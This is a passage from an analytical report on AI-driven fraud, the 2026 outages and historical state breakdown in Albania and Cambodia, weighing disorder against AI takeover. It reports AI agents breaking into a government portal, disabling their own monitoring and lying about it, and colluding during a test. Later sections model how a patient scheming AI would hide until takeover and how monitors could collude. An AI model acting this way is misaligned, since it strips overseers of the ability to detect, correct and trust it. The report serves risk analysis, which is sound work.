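Software projects have had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the reports his project received that year were AI-generated junk. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) says that fewer than 5% of reports since the start of 2025 described real flaws, down from more than 15% before. Stenberg ended cash rewards for reports in January 2026, though the rewards could have attracted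 careless reports even without AI. By late 2026, AI was also finding real flaws faster than companies could safely fix them.

### Trust in institutions

Americans' trust in the federal government had fallen long before chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025), the share who trusted it to do what is right at least most of the time was 73% in 1958, has stayed below 30% since 2007, and fell from 22% in 2024 to 17% in 2025. Wars, scandals, a financial crisis and growing partisanship could all have reduced trust over those decades. The latest drop is small by comparison, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of a change of president.

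For the collapse pathway, it matters more whether victims still think reporting a crime is worthwhile. The survey estimate of frauds in England and Wales rose from 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 to 4.2 million in the following year, but reports to the national fraud line fell by 4%, from about one for every 10 frauds to one for every 14. Some victims may have given up on the police, while others may have told only their bank, which is sensible if they mainly want a refund. The comparison is also rough, because the survey covers only individuals, while businesses can use the fraud line too.

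Fraud also makes some businesses more cautious. In a 2024 survey cited in the UK government's strategy, 8% of the businesses that had experienced fraud felt discouraged from going ahead with planned activities. Akerlof described this kind of lost trade, but 8% is far from a market shutting down.

### The November 2026 outages

Several large American computer systems failed over about a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email went down, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency all had outages. Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by an attack, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could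 AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

The companies gave ordinary and mostly different causes. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by Rohit Krishnan, who found nothing as bad since August 2013, so a comparable run of outages occurred long before generative AI.

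T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, did not accept the reassurance. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), he calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Whether he is right depends on how common serious outages are. If they happen independently and average one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is only about 0.06%, but the chance of at least one such week in 13 years is about one in three. If they average one every two weeks, that chance falls to about 1%. Without an agreed count of ordinary outages, the cluster alone can't show whether it was a coincidence.

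AI may still have played an indirect part. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI finds weaknesses across huge numbers of systems at once, which pushes companies and agencies to patch them all immediately. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. An older explanation is dependence on a few suppliers. After outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare in late 2025, experts in The Week's *Blackouts* thought each outage now affected more people because so many websites relied on the same few companies. They said outages were not becoming more common.

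Engineers responded well, restoring most services within hours or days. Detection was worse, since Microsoft's defect had gone unnoticed for months. Identifying the causes depends largely on trusting the organisations that failed, which is why several of the experts want a proper investigation. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a single agent was behind the failures but said that nobody could rule it out. If AI did cause a breakdown, officials would probably say much the same things in the first week, and the public would have little way to tell the difference.

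### Correcting AI after the 2026 incidents

Detection has been the weakest part of the response to misconduct by AI agents. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the government only heard about it in September. Until then, the people best placed to check what the agent had seen didn't know about the break-in. The delay could have been far more serious if the portal had held patient records.

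OpenAI has done better at stopping its systems. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works only on OpenAI's own machines, and only after someone has noticed a reason to give the order.

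The first pause evidently didn't prevent the failure that led to the second. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it requires a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. It also reviews each model before staff use it and again before release. These rules address the causes of several of the summer's incidents. But on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Rules that depend on monitoring are less reliable if agents can weaken it.

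Lawsuits are slower. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Eight other states had sued in October over other harms, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, as Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports. The suits haven't stopped or prevented anything so far. They could help with attribution if they bring internal records into court, and large damages would give every developer a reason to spend more on safeguards. Both would take years, and by then developers will have replaced the models in question several times.

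The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, is meant to improve detection. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to audit against. Outside auditors could still have shortened the Medicare delay if they had been able to see incident logs and been required to tell the people affected.

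Anthropic has tried to act before a failure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other developers are not waiting. Anthropic has also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This second measure matters more for fraud, since it could keep a better tool away from criminals for a while. It is too early to say whether either measure will prevent anything.

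### Do warning shots help?

Some people expect visible harm from AI to build support for action. Others expect superficial fixes, or expect people to get tired of warnings or worry about the wrong thing. The summer's incidents are the first good test of these views, and they give some support to each side.

The speed of the political change favours the optimists. On 14 September, President Trump called fears about AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and on 29 September he signed the Accord with the companies. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules within months. About 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including some of their founders and chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing AI development. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, presents their statement as a response to warning shots, but the signatories don't mention any incident in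 it and argue from the prospect of companies automating AI research. A prominent safety researcher also resigned from Anthropic in September, so the incidents may not be the only reason the mood changed.

The sceptics can point out that little of this is binding. The Accord is voluntary, and Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The outages offer some support for the worry about distraction. Much of the public argument was about whether AI had attacked the country, while fewer people demanded a solution to the duller problems of rushed patches and reliance on a few suppliers. There is less evidence of fatigue, since the incidents are only months old.

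Fraud has tested institutions for longer, and the results support the sceptics. Inspectors, auditors and think tanks have told the British government for years that fraud is the most common crime and that hardly anyone investigates it, yet prosecutions fell by more than half. Police Professional's *Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police* (2026) reports that the head of the force warned in July 2026 that the response must speed up. The harm was visible all along, but it came as millions of separate losses, many of which banks refunded.

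To serve as a warning shot, an incident probably needs a date, a culprit and a well-known victim. The Hugging Face attack had all three, and action followed within weeks, much as a pandemic prompts cooperation in Ånestrand's story. Most harm on the collapse pathway lacks these features, so the pathway may produce unusually few warnings. A spectacular theft by an AI agent could serve as one, if investigators managed to attribute it.

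### Proposals for adaptation and resilience

Most proposals for dealing with fraud aim to prevent it rather than catch more fraudsters. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, wants a national crime prevention agency, protected funding for fraud policing and a legal duty on companies to share data, Jacques reports. National Technology News' *Police Foundation calls for revamp of UK fraud strategy* quotes a complaint that police work and government targets focus too much on arrests and prosecutions. There is only one charge for every 760 frauds, so even with ten times as many charges, fraudsters would face little risk of being charged. Blocking a phone number can stop thousands of calls.

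The British government has adopted part of this approach. Its strategy commits £31 million to an Online Crime Centre, in which police, intelligence agencies, banks, and telecoms and technology companies pool data so that they can block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. Bono's model recommends a similar sharing of warnings. For cases without enough evidence to prosecute, the strategy favours civil claims. One online retailer won 590 of them against people who had committed returns fraud, and 438 of those defendants have paid a total of £271,000, or about £620 each. Civil claims could work against dishonest shoppers in Britain, but they are unlikely to deter scam compounds in countries such as Cambodia.

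The timetable is the main weakness. The government planned to open the Online Crime Centre in April 2026, but a scheme for tracing fraudulent calls to their source is due only by early 2028, and a recognised profession for economic crime specialists by 2029. If fraud kept growing by 11% a year, it would be about 37% higher by 2029. Criminals can adopt a new AI tool in an afternoon. Institutions that can change a rule quickly, as arXiv did, will have an advantage even if the first version of the rule works badly.

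The obvious remedy for outages is a backup that doesn't depend on the same supplier. Mehdi Daoudi, whose company monitors internet performance, complains in The Week that everyone relies on one supplier and is then surprised when there is a problem. Installing security patches in stages would limit the damage from a faulty patch, but it would also give attackers more time to exploit the flaws that the patches fix, and AI makes that delay more dangerous.

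Clark goes further, suggesting that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet, where they would act like white blood cells. He bases this on an experimental computer worm that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks and runs that model on the machines it takes over. In tests, the worm detected about 80% of vulnerabilities, exploited about 53% of those and copied itself in 88% of the successful cases, so about 37% of the vulnerabilities led to a new copy. No company could shut down such a worm centrally, because each copy runs independently on hijacked machines.

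Defensive agents might find the copies faster than human investigators could. But they would need permission to enter or disconnect other people's computers, and a fault in them could spread as widely as the copies. Developers would also have to build them on several models so that they would not all fail together.

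## Historical cases of fraud, state breakdown and recovery

Fraud has contributed to the breakdown of a state at least once, in Albania in 1997. About 2,000 people died, but the worst of the disorder lasted only months, partly because other countries sent troops, accountants and money. In Cambodia, scam gangs appear to have bought protection from people who should be suppressing them, though the state still functions. Neither case began with AI, and neither is close to a permanent collapse.

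### How the Albanian schemes grew

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. It fails once the payments it owes exceed the money new investors bring in.

*The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis 2000) traces the schemes to the country's poor banking system. Albania was the poorest country in Europe when it began its transition from communism in 1991. Three state banks held more than 90% of deposits, and a payment from one to another could take over 15 days. By the end of 1995, almost half of the loans at two of these banks were overdue, and the central bank had limited how much they could lend. Jarvis worked for the International Monetary Fund, which advised Albania during the crisis, so he knew the details well but was also judging his own employer.

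Businesses turned to informal lenders, which took deposits without a licence. These lenders were useful, and both the government and the IMF were content to leave them alone. Other companies looked similar but invested the deposits in their own ventures, some of which were probably criminal. These companies paid depositors 4–5% interest a month. Jarvis can't tell whether they were ever solvent, but by 1996 they were pyramid schemes.

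In December 1995, the United Nations suspended its sanctions against Yugoslavia, which ended a smuggling trade through Albania that had probably funded some of the companies. In January 1996, the companies raised their rates to 6% a month. New competitors then pushed rates higher. Two of them, Xhafferi and Populli, had no real business, yet they attracted more than a million depositors within a few months, in a country of about 3.5 million people. By November 1996, Xhafferi was promising to triple deposits in three months, or 44% a month. This competition for savers brought the collapse closer because, if depositors leave their money in, a debt growing by 8% a month doubles in nine months, while one growing by 44% doubles in less than two.

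People sold their homes and farmers sold their livestock to invest. Tirana Times describes an employer who offered twice the money for a public-sector job and still couldn't hire anyone, because residents earned more from the schemes than from working.

By November the schemes owed $1.2 billion, about 45% of Albania's output that year. Jarvis also gives a total of $1.7 billion, or 64%, based largely on reports by auditors and administrators. Either percentage is several hundred times the share of output Americans now report losing to fraud each year, although a debt that includes promised interest isn't strictly comparable with annual losses.

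### Why nobody stopped them

The governor of Albania's central bank recognised the danger but had almost no support. A law passed in February 1996 allowed only banks to take household deposits, and the governor told the companies that they were breaking it. The chief prosecutor decided that the law did not apply to them, and the justice ministry refused to interpret it. The governor wrote to the government every month about the interest rates on offer.

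Several of the companies had contributed to the ruling party's election campaign. In November, when the first schemes were already in trouble, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals to celebrate the fifth anniversary of VEFA, the largest company. The president defended the companies against suspicions that they were laundering money for the Mafia. The government set up a committee of academics to investigate, but it never met.

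Officials also wrongly assumed that only schemes without real investments were fraudulent, and that VEFA was sound because it owned supermarkets, restaurants and a cruise ship. When administrators eventually took over VEFA, it had about $30 million in assets and owed $250 million, not counting interest.

The IMF gave its first strong warning in August 1996, when nobody yet knew how big the schemes were. In October Albania's finance minister finally warned the public. Many people angrily accused the IMF of trying to close the country's most successful firms. The final rush of deposits came in November.

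### From bankruptcy to anarchy

A scheme called Sude defaulted on 19 November, and people stopped depositing money in the others. In January 1997, Sude and a much larger company, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy. Riots broke out, especially in the southern city of Vlore, where Gjallica was based.

The government now refused to compensate depositors with public money and froze $250 million that Xhafferi and Populli held in banks, about 10% of national output. Jarvis praises both decisions. But the government left the largest schemes alone, and VEFA kept advertising on television during the worst of the violence.

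Few people felt much loyalty to this government, since many believed it had rigged the May 1996 election. It lost control of the south and resigned on 8 March. Most soldiers and police deserted. Rioters in the south and the president's supporters in the north looted armouries, and almost a million weapons disappeared. Tax revenue collapsed as people burned customs posts and tax offices.

An interim government of all the main parties invited an Italian-led multinational force. It arrived in April, and the capital and the northern cities grew calmer. Elections in June gave the opposition a clear majority, and the president resigned. The new parliament passed a law putting foreign accountants in charge of the schemes. The owners resisted with lawsuits and threats of violence, and the accountants did not control all the companies until March 1998. Output fell by 7% in 1997 and grew by 8% in 1998,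 which brought it back to its 1996 level.

### How closely Albania fits the collapse pathway

| Step in the pathway | What happened in Albania | Role of the young, weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rises | More than a million people invested within months | Large: savers had few reliable banks |
| Enforcement saturates | This did not happen, because prosecutors chose not to act | Large: senior politicians supported the companies |
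| People can't tell true from false | Frauds looked like useful lenders, and politicians vouched for them | Moderate: investors in rich countries fall for frauds too |
| Correcting institutions lose capacity | Soldiers and police deserted, and tax revenue collapsed | Large: many people already considered the government illegitimate |
| Uncorrected faults add to the crime | Owners drained their companies while disorder delayed the accountants | Moderate: corrupt courts and a divided parliament added to the delay |

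The last row is the part of the Albanian case most like the feedback loop between crime and failed correction. But the second row is a serious mismatch, because Albanian investigators did not have too many cases. The authorities eventually put only 17 companies into administration, and a willing prosecutor could have started with the largest two or three.

The losses also differ in timing. Investors in a pyramid scheme can all lose their money in the same week, and they all know whom to blame. Losses from AI-driven fraud are scattered and often refunded, so they are less likely to start a riot. A correlated failure could cause losses more like Albania's, for example if a fault in a widely used AI system let thieves empty accounts at many banks on one day.

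Jarvis rejects the idea that uniquely Albanian conditions produced the schemes, pointing to MMM in Russia, Caritas in Romania, and smaller schemes in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. These examples support the view that mass fraud can happen in many countries. But none of them brought down a government, so they give little reason to expect that mass fraud elsewhere would. Albania had exceptionally large schemes for its economy and an exceptionally weak state.

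### Frauds that governments contained

Britain survived a comparable fraud in 1720. The South Sea Company was supposed to profit from trade but did little real business. Its managers drove up the share price by lending investors money to buy more shares, and they bribed politicians with discounted ones. The king and much of the aristocracy invested. Heavy trading began shortly before April, and by December the price had collapsed.

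Parliament voted to seize the assets of those responsible, including the corrupt politicians. Jarvis reports that trustees needed more than seven years to recover about £2 million. The government took back the debt that the South Sea Company had assumed, and the company's political sponsors lost office, but the state kept functioning. Parliament was better at containing the consequences of the fraud than at containing the fraud. Its one attempt to regulate the market during the boom, the Bubble Act, was meant to protect the company from rivals, and it backfired when speculators in those rivals had to sell South Sea shares to pay their debts.

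Prompt action also saved some depositors' money in Albania. Depositors got back about half of their money from Xhafferi and 60% from Populli, the two schemes whose accounts the government froze in January 1997. The owners of the other schemes kept control for most of that year or longer, and Jarvis expected the remaining assets to cover less than 10% of what the companies owed. In 1998, parliament gave the central bank specific powers to stop unlicensed banking. The government also closed one of the three state banks and privatised another. No new pyramid schemes seem to have appeared by the time Jarvis was writing. The state was still poor and its courts corrupt, but its officials, unlike their predecessors, wanted to stop the fraud.

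These cases aren't enough to estimate how often large frauds destroy states. Albania is well known because its state broke down, whereas a fraud that a regulator stops in its first month leaves little for historians to study. An estimate would require a list of large frauds that included the forgotten ones. The cases suggest only that even an enormous fraud doesn't usually destroy a state whose police and courts people obey.

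### When fraud buys protection

*China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, estimates that scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar took in $43.8 billion in 2023, equivalent to about 40% of the three countries' combined output. It also cites a UN estimate that centres in Cambodia and Myanmar held 220,000 people as forced labourers.

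Estimates of scam revenue in Cambodia alone start at $12.5 billion a year, more than the garment industry's $9.3 billion. Frank on Fraud's *Cambodia’s $19 Billion Scam Empire Is Run By Government* summarises a report whose upper estimate is $19 billion, or 60% of national output. Ranganath (2026), in *Cambodian cyber fraud networks made $19 bn in revenue in 2025*, gives the same figure but puts it at nearly 40%. The two percentages imply different sizes for Cambodia's economy, about $32 billion and $48 billion.

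Neither percentage is scams' share of the economy, because output measures the goods and services a country produces, not stolen money. The Star's *Economists explain myth of Cambodia’s scam income relationship to GDP* (2026) describes how Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, DC, made this mistake when she said that 40–60% of output was "derived from scam revenue". Much of the money may also never enter Cambodia.

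The revenue figures are uncertain because gangs don't disclose their income. The estimate for the three countries is 3.5 times the total losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2023. Unreported losses and victims outside America could explain the gap, but so could an inflated estimate.

Even much lower revenue would leave plenty for bribes. A compound might earn $50 million a year and have a 30% chance of a raid that would close it for a year. An official who could reduce that chance to 5% would be worth up to $12.5 million a year to the owners, far more than a police salary. In the enforcement model, this reduction has the same effect as dismissing five-sixths of the investigators. Unlike saturation, bribery can protect offenders even when investigators have time to spare, and more fraud brings in more money for bribes.

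The evidence that scam centres in Cambodia have political protection is strong but incomplete. Melbourne Asia Review's *How online scam centres have enabled crime syndicates to infiltrate Cambodia* reports ties between crime syndicates and members of the political elite. Its main example is Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Holding Group, who advised the prime minister, Hun Manet, and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen. Chen gave $3 million to the government's Covid response and received an honorary title. American prosecutors charged him in October 2025 with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and the group has denied wrongdoing. In Myanmar, civil war has left armed groups in control of many border areas, so scam centre owners can seek protection from a militia instead.

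Amnesty International (2025) visited more than 50 Cambodian scam compounds during 18 months of research and accused the government of deliberately ignoring slavery and torture in them. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* assesses the government's crackdown from July 2025 to the end of April 2026. According to The Vibes' *Amnesty report casts doubt on Cambodia’s anti-scam drive* (2026), the organisation had identified 86 compounds by April, up from 53 a year earlier. JURIST's *Widespread abuses persist in Cambodia cyber-scam compounds despite crackdown* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the 86 appeared to have escaped government intervention. That leaves at most about 25 where the authorities visibly intervened.

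The rise from 53 to 86 known compounds doesn't prove that the industry grew, because researchers who keep looking will find compounds they had missed. The low rate of intervention is more informative. A shortage of police could explain why a government raided only a quarter of the compounds, but it would be a weaker explanation if the government knew where the rest were and foreign governments were pressing it to act.

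Cambodia resembles the version of the pathway that ends in lasting institutional decay. It may be more stable than Albania was, because most of the scams' victims live abroad and can't vote or riot in Phnom Penh. AI could weaken the tie between scam gangs and officials, since a gang that automated its scams would no longer need a walled compound or an official to protect it.

### Would a collapse be permanent?

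Most research on recovery concerns disasters far worse than anything fraud has caused. The violence in Albania, for example, killed about 0.06% of the population. In a 2020 study for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to human extinction. She defines collapse as the loss, for more than six months, of almost all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and effective government. Even if 90% of people died and the climate cooled severely, she considers extinction very unlikely. She thinks it becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

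Her argument relies on survivors living in scattered groups whose fates are mostly independent. If 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that this is too low if the groups' fates are linked. Adding a 1% chance of a disaster that wiped out every group would raise the risk about thirtyfold, to slightly over 1%. An engineered virus might do that, but fraud and faulty banking software could not. AI systems that hunted down survivors might, but that would be a takeover rather than disorder.

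Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* estimates that survivors reduced to hunting and gathering would take about 5,000 years to rebuild an industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn also cites archaeological evidence that societies with more past declines recovered faster from new ones, which suggests that a civilisation with few past declines may recover more slowly.

In a draft from 2019–2020, Rodriguez estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering a technological civilisation. She expected surviving books, tools and skills to cut the recovery time to between 100 and 3,700 years, or at most 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change, and warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. Both writers also assume the world has lost its farms and industry. Collapse from AI-driven fraud, theft and disorder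 could leave farms and industry working while courts and banks fail, which should make rebuilding much easier.

Davies (2024) is more pessimistic in *From Regions to the World*. He argues that past collapses were regional, so other civilisations carried on, and neighbours of similar complexity often stepped in before a society collapsed completely. He thinks the close connections between today's economies make a general crisis less likely than in the past, but also make recovery from a full collapse unlikely. Albania supports his point about neighbours, since it relied on Italian-led troops, foreign accountants and emergency loans. An example from Jehn also supports it. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years because it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised, and there would be no such countries after a worldwide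 collapse.

AI could cause a shock of this kind if banks and governments everywhere relied on a few models with the same fault. But Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to imagine a catastrophe that affects the whole world equally, and AI-driven disorder would probably be uneven too. Countries that used less AI, or that could disconnect their payment systems from everyone else's, might be able to help. Davies gives good reason to expect less help than Albania got, but doesn't show that no help would come.

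Unlike earlier causes of collapse, AI could also remain active afterwards. Albania's schemes stopped when they ran out of money, and the owners went to prison or fled. Rogue agents might keep stealing as long as they could find computers to run on. This would matter most in a partial collapse that disabled the police but left power stations running. If the electricity failed for months, most agents would stop, although people might restart stored copies later.

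In estimating the odds of recovery, Rodriguez leaves out any such threat and assumes that only natural hazards could wipe out the survivors, with a chance of about 1 in 870,000 each year. Humanity would then have a 99.6% chance of lasting through a recovery of 3,700 years. If leftover AI systems added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, that chance would fall to about 69%, because even a small yearly risk adds up over thousands of years.

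Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, summarises his 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in a comment on a post by A Happier World. He considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. He thinks the more important question is what kind of society would emerge, and he worries that its political and ethical systems might be much worse than today's. In Albania, whoever had looted the most weapons might have decided who governed if foreign troops had not helped to restore enough order for an election.

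## Which would come first, disorder or takeover

Some disorder will almost certainly come before any takeover, because it needs less capable AI and has already begun. It is less clear whether disorder would lead to collapse before AI became able to take over. Institutions tend to weaken over years, while Christiano thinks AI might be able to overthrow a government within a year. Disorder could also make a takeover easier by weakening the people who would otherwise have stopped it.

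### The two paths compared

| Feature | Collapse pathway | Competent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Enough to deceive customers and break into poorly defended systems | Enough to defeat governments, or to control what they depend on |
| Coordination among AIs | None | A lot, unless one system is far ahead of the rest |
| Visibility of early harm | High, because victims complain | Low, because the AI avoids exposing itself |
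| Who gains | Thieves, corrupt officials and sellers of private protection | The AI systems |
| Speed | Years | Possibly months, after a quiet period |
| What fails last | Basic public order, after fraud units, courts and regulators | Ordinary institutions, which look healthy until people lose control of them |
| Chance of recovery | Usually good | Poor, because the AI would resist |

The main reason to expect disorder first is that it requires less capable AI. An AI system that can imitate a grandson on the phone can already add to disorder. To take over, AI would have to beat armies, intelligence agencies and other companies' AI, or already run the systems they depend on. Disorder also doesn't require thieves to coordinate, since several thousand unrelated frauds can overwhelm a bank's staff as thoroughly as a planned attack.

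Disorder may also limit itself. Thieves need a working economy, with people who have savings, banks that complete payments and shops that accept the stolen money. As these fail, crime pays less, and some of it should stop. Albania's pyramid schemes ended in roughly this way when new deposits ran out. By contrast, an AI system that had taken over might lose very little if human institutions failed.

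*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which reviews 40 published scenarios, distinguishes *bounded* from *strict* loss of control, which helps with the last row. In bounded loss of control, people can eventually contain the damage, even if they have to shut down or replace critical servers. In strict loss of control, the damage is worldwide and permanent, as in human extinction. Disorder would normally be bounded, while a successful takeover could well be strict. The review found fewer strict scenarios than bounded ones, and suggests this may be because there are few ways to cause extinction, or because such scenarios involve so many unknowns that they are hard to describe.

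Speed could reverse the expected order. At their recent growth rate, reported American fraud losses would take about 15 years to reach even 1% of the country's output. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano gives a chance of about one in three that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. If he is right, takeover could become possible while most courts and banks are still coping. If AI progress stalled for a decade, thieves would have much longer to exhaust them. (Faster progress would speed up fraud too, but institutions would probably still take time to fail.)

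### What each would look like beforehand

If society were on the path to collapse from AI-driven disorder, investigators would have more cases each year and developers would take longer to repair known faults. AI agents would commit many small offences, often clumsily, and about as often when watched as when unwatched.

A coming takeover would leave fainter signs, and safe AI would produce almost all of them too. As models improved, they would misbehave less in tests, particularly when they recognised the tests. AI monitors would report few problems with the systems they watched. Companies and governments would give AI more important jobs because it had done the earlier ones well.

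The most useful evidence would be models acting differently when they think nobody is watching. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can become aware of being tested, and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would need this ability. But a model that behaves better during a test may not be plotting anything, just as a pupil who behaves better during a school inspection probably isn't.

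Many of the 2026 incidents fit both paths. An observation favours one path only if it is more likely on that path than on the other. If a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal were 60% likely on the collapse path and 50% likely before a takeover, someone who started with even odds should move only to 6 to 5 in favour of collapse. Repeated petty theft by the most capable models would be much stronger evidence for collapse, because a system patiently planning a takeover would avoid it. A secret arrangement between a model and its monitor would be much stronger evidence for takeover, since collapse doesn't require one.

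### The case for disorder first

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts bad outcomes into categories, including catastrophic misuse, takeover by AI, and rule by a few people. Barak expects AI to turn out well on balance. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can) does turn out badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event is to blame. He compares this to the First World War, which started from structural tensions and one trigger. None of the countries involved intended a four-year global conflict.

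In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and bars the public from new models, so only developers and security agencies have the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

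Fraud and theft hardly appear in this story, and the final damage comes from war. The story supports the idea behind the collapse pathway that things could go very badly without anyone seizing power, but not that crime would be the main cause. Barak's guess is also easier to accept because "hot mess" is such a broad category. It can include milder versions of all the other families, so it should get a fairly large share of the probability.

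Barak thinks takeover is less likely partly because current models show only bounded misalignment, meaning they may do a task badly but generally don't pursue a secret goal. He therefore thinks AI monitors remain usable. For example, if one model pays a company's invoices and another checks the payments for fraud, either can fail at its task, but without secret goals they have no reason to collude. Adding more monitors then helps. Five monitors that each independently catch half of all bad payments would together catch about 97%, but they would catch none if they shared a secret goal of letting those payments through. The monitor can also be more capable than the model it watches, whereas people who fear scheming may have to rely on weaker models that they trust more.

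Barak argues that current models haven't schemed even though they are capable of it. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. But the Hugging Face agents colluded while trying to pass their test, so monitors may be less dependable than Barak hopes, even if he is right about models' goals.

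He also does not claim that bounded misalignment will last. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI helps to build its successors, because an exact balance is unlikely. After ten generations, a 10% fall per generation would leave about a third of the original misalignment, while a 10% rise would make it 2.6 times as large. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this remains to be seen.

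In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a different idea, that individual AI models fail erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into *bias*, the part that repeats, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent on the hardest ones, and sometimes less. The paper concludes that future AI may sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

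This favours disorder, since a takeover would probably require a long and consistent effort. But the paper's measure is the erratic share of total error. If a model's total error fell from 40 to 10 while the erratic share rose from 50% to 80%, its erratic error would still fall from 20 to 8. The tests also used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, mostly on tasks with clear right answers. According to the paper, consistent errors could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were chasing scores, which is closer to that case.

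An AI safety researcher who wrote a month-by-month response to *AI 2027* thinks the scenario is unrealistically smooth, because wars, scandals and strange laws will interrupt any orderly sequence. The researcher predicts worse security, more rogue agents, and more confusion and anger over whether AI systems are people. In the researcher's version, by August 2027 clumsy agents are loose on the internet, earning money largely by flattering people and begging. Several others, more capable, have tried to escape their data centres, and hardly anyone outside AI safety cares. Yet the researcher considers takeover the realistic ending, most likely in 2028. Someone can therefore expect disorder first and still expect takeover to do the worst damage.

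### Why misaligned AI might wait

Developers retrain or replace AI systems that misbehave openly, so over time the remaining misaligned systems should mainly be those too weak to do much harm and those patient enough to hide. One commenter on *AI 2027* contrasted a delinquent AI, whose offences developers would easily notice and train away, with a spy, which would have no reason to do anything obviously harmful until the time came to take over.

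Imagine 1,000 misaligned systems, 900 of them impatient and 100 patient. Each month, developers catch and replace 10% of the impatient ones and 1% of the patient ones. After three years, about 20 impatient and 70 patient systems remain. The patient share has risen from 10% to 77%, although no system has become more patient. If some systems also learned from punishment to hide their thefts, as Karnofsky fears, the patient share would be higher.

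Disorder would weaken this selection. If overstretched developers caught only 2% of the impatient systems each month, about 435 of them would remain after three years, still committing petty offences, and patient systems would make up only 14% of all remaining systems. The two paths are therefore alternatives to some extent, because effective correction of visible offences prevents disorder but leaves the patient systems in place.

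A capable schemer would also have its own reasons to avoid petty crime. Let *V* be the value it places on a takeover, and *P* its chance of eventually succeeding if nobody exposes it first. A theft would bring it *g* and has a chance *q* of exposing it. The theft is worthwhile only if

*g* > *qPV*.

If the takeover is worth a million times as much as the theft, and its chance of success is 1%, the theft is worthwhile only if the risk of exposure is below one in 10,000. A weak system with a one-in-ten-million chance of taking over would do better to steal, even if it were sure to be caught. This implies that weak AI would commit petty crimes and strong AI would behave well, unless a theft raised its chance of taking over, for example by paying for secret computing power.

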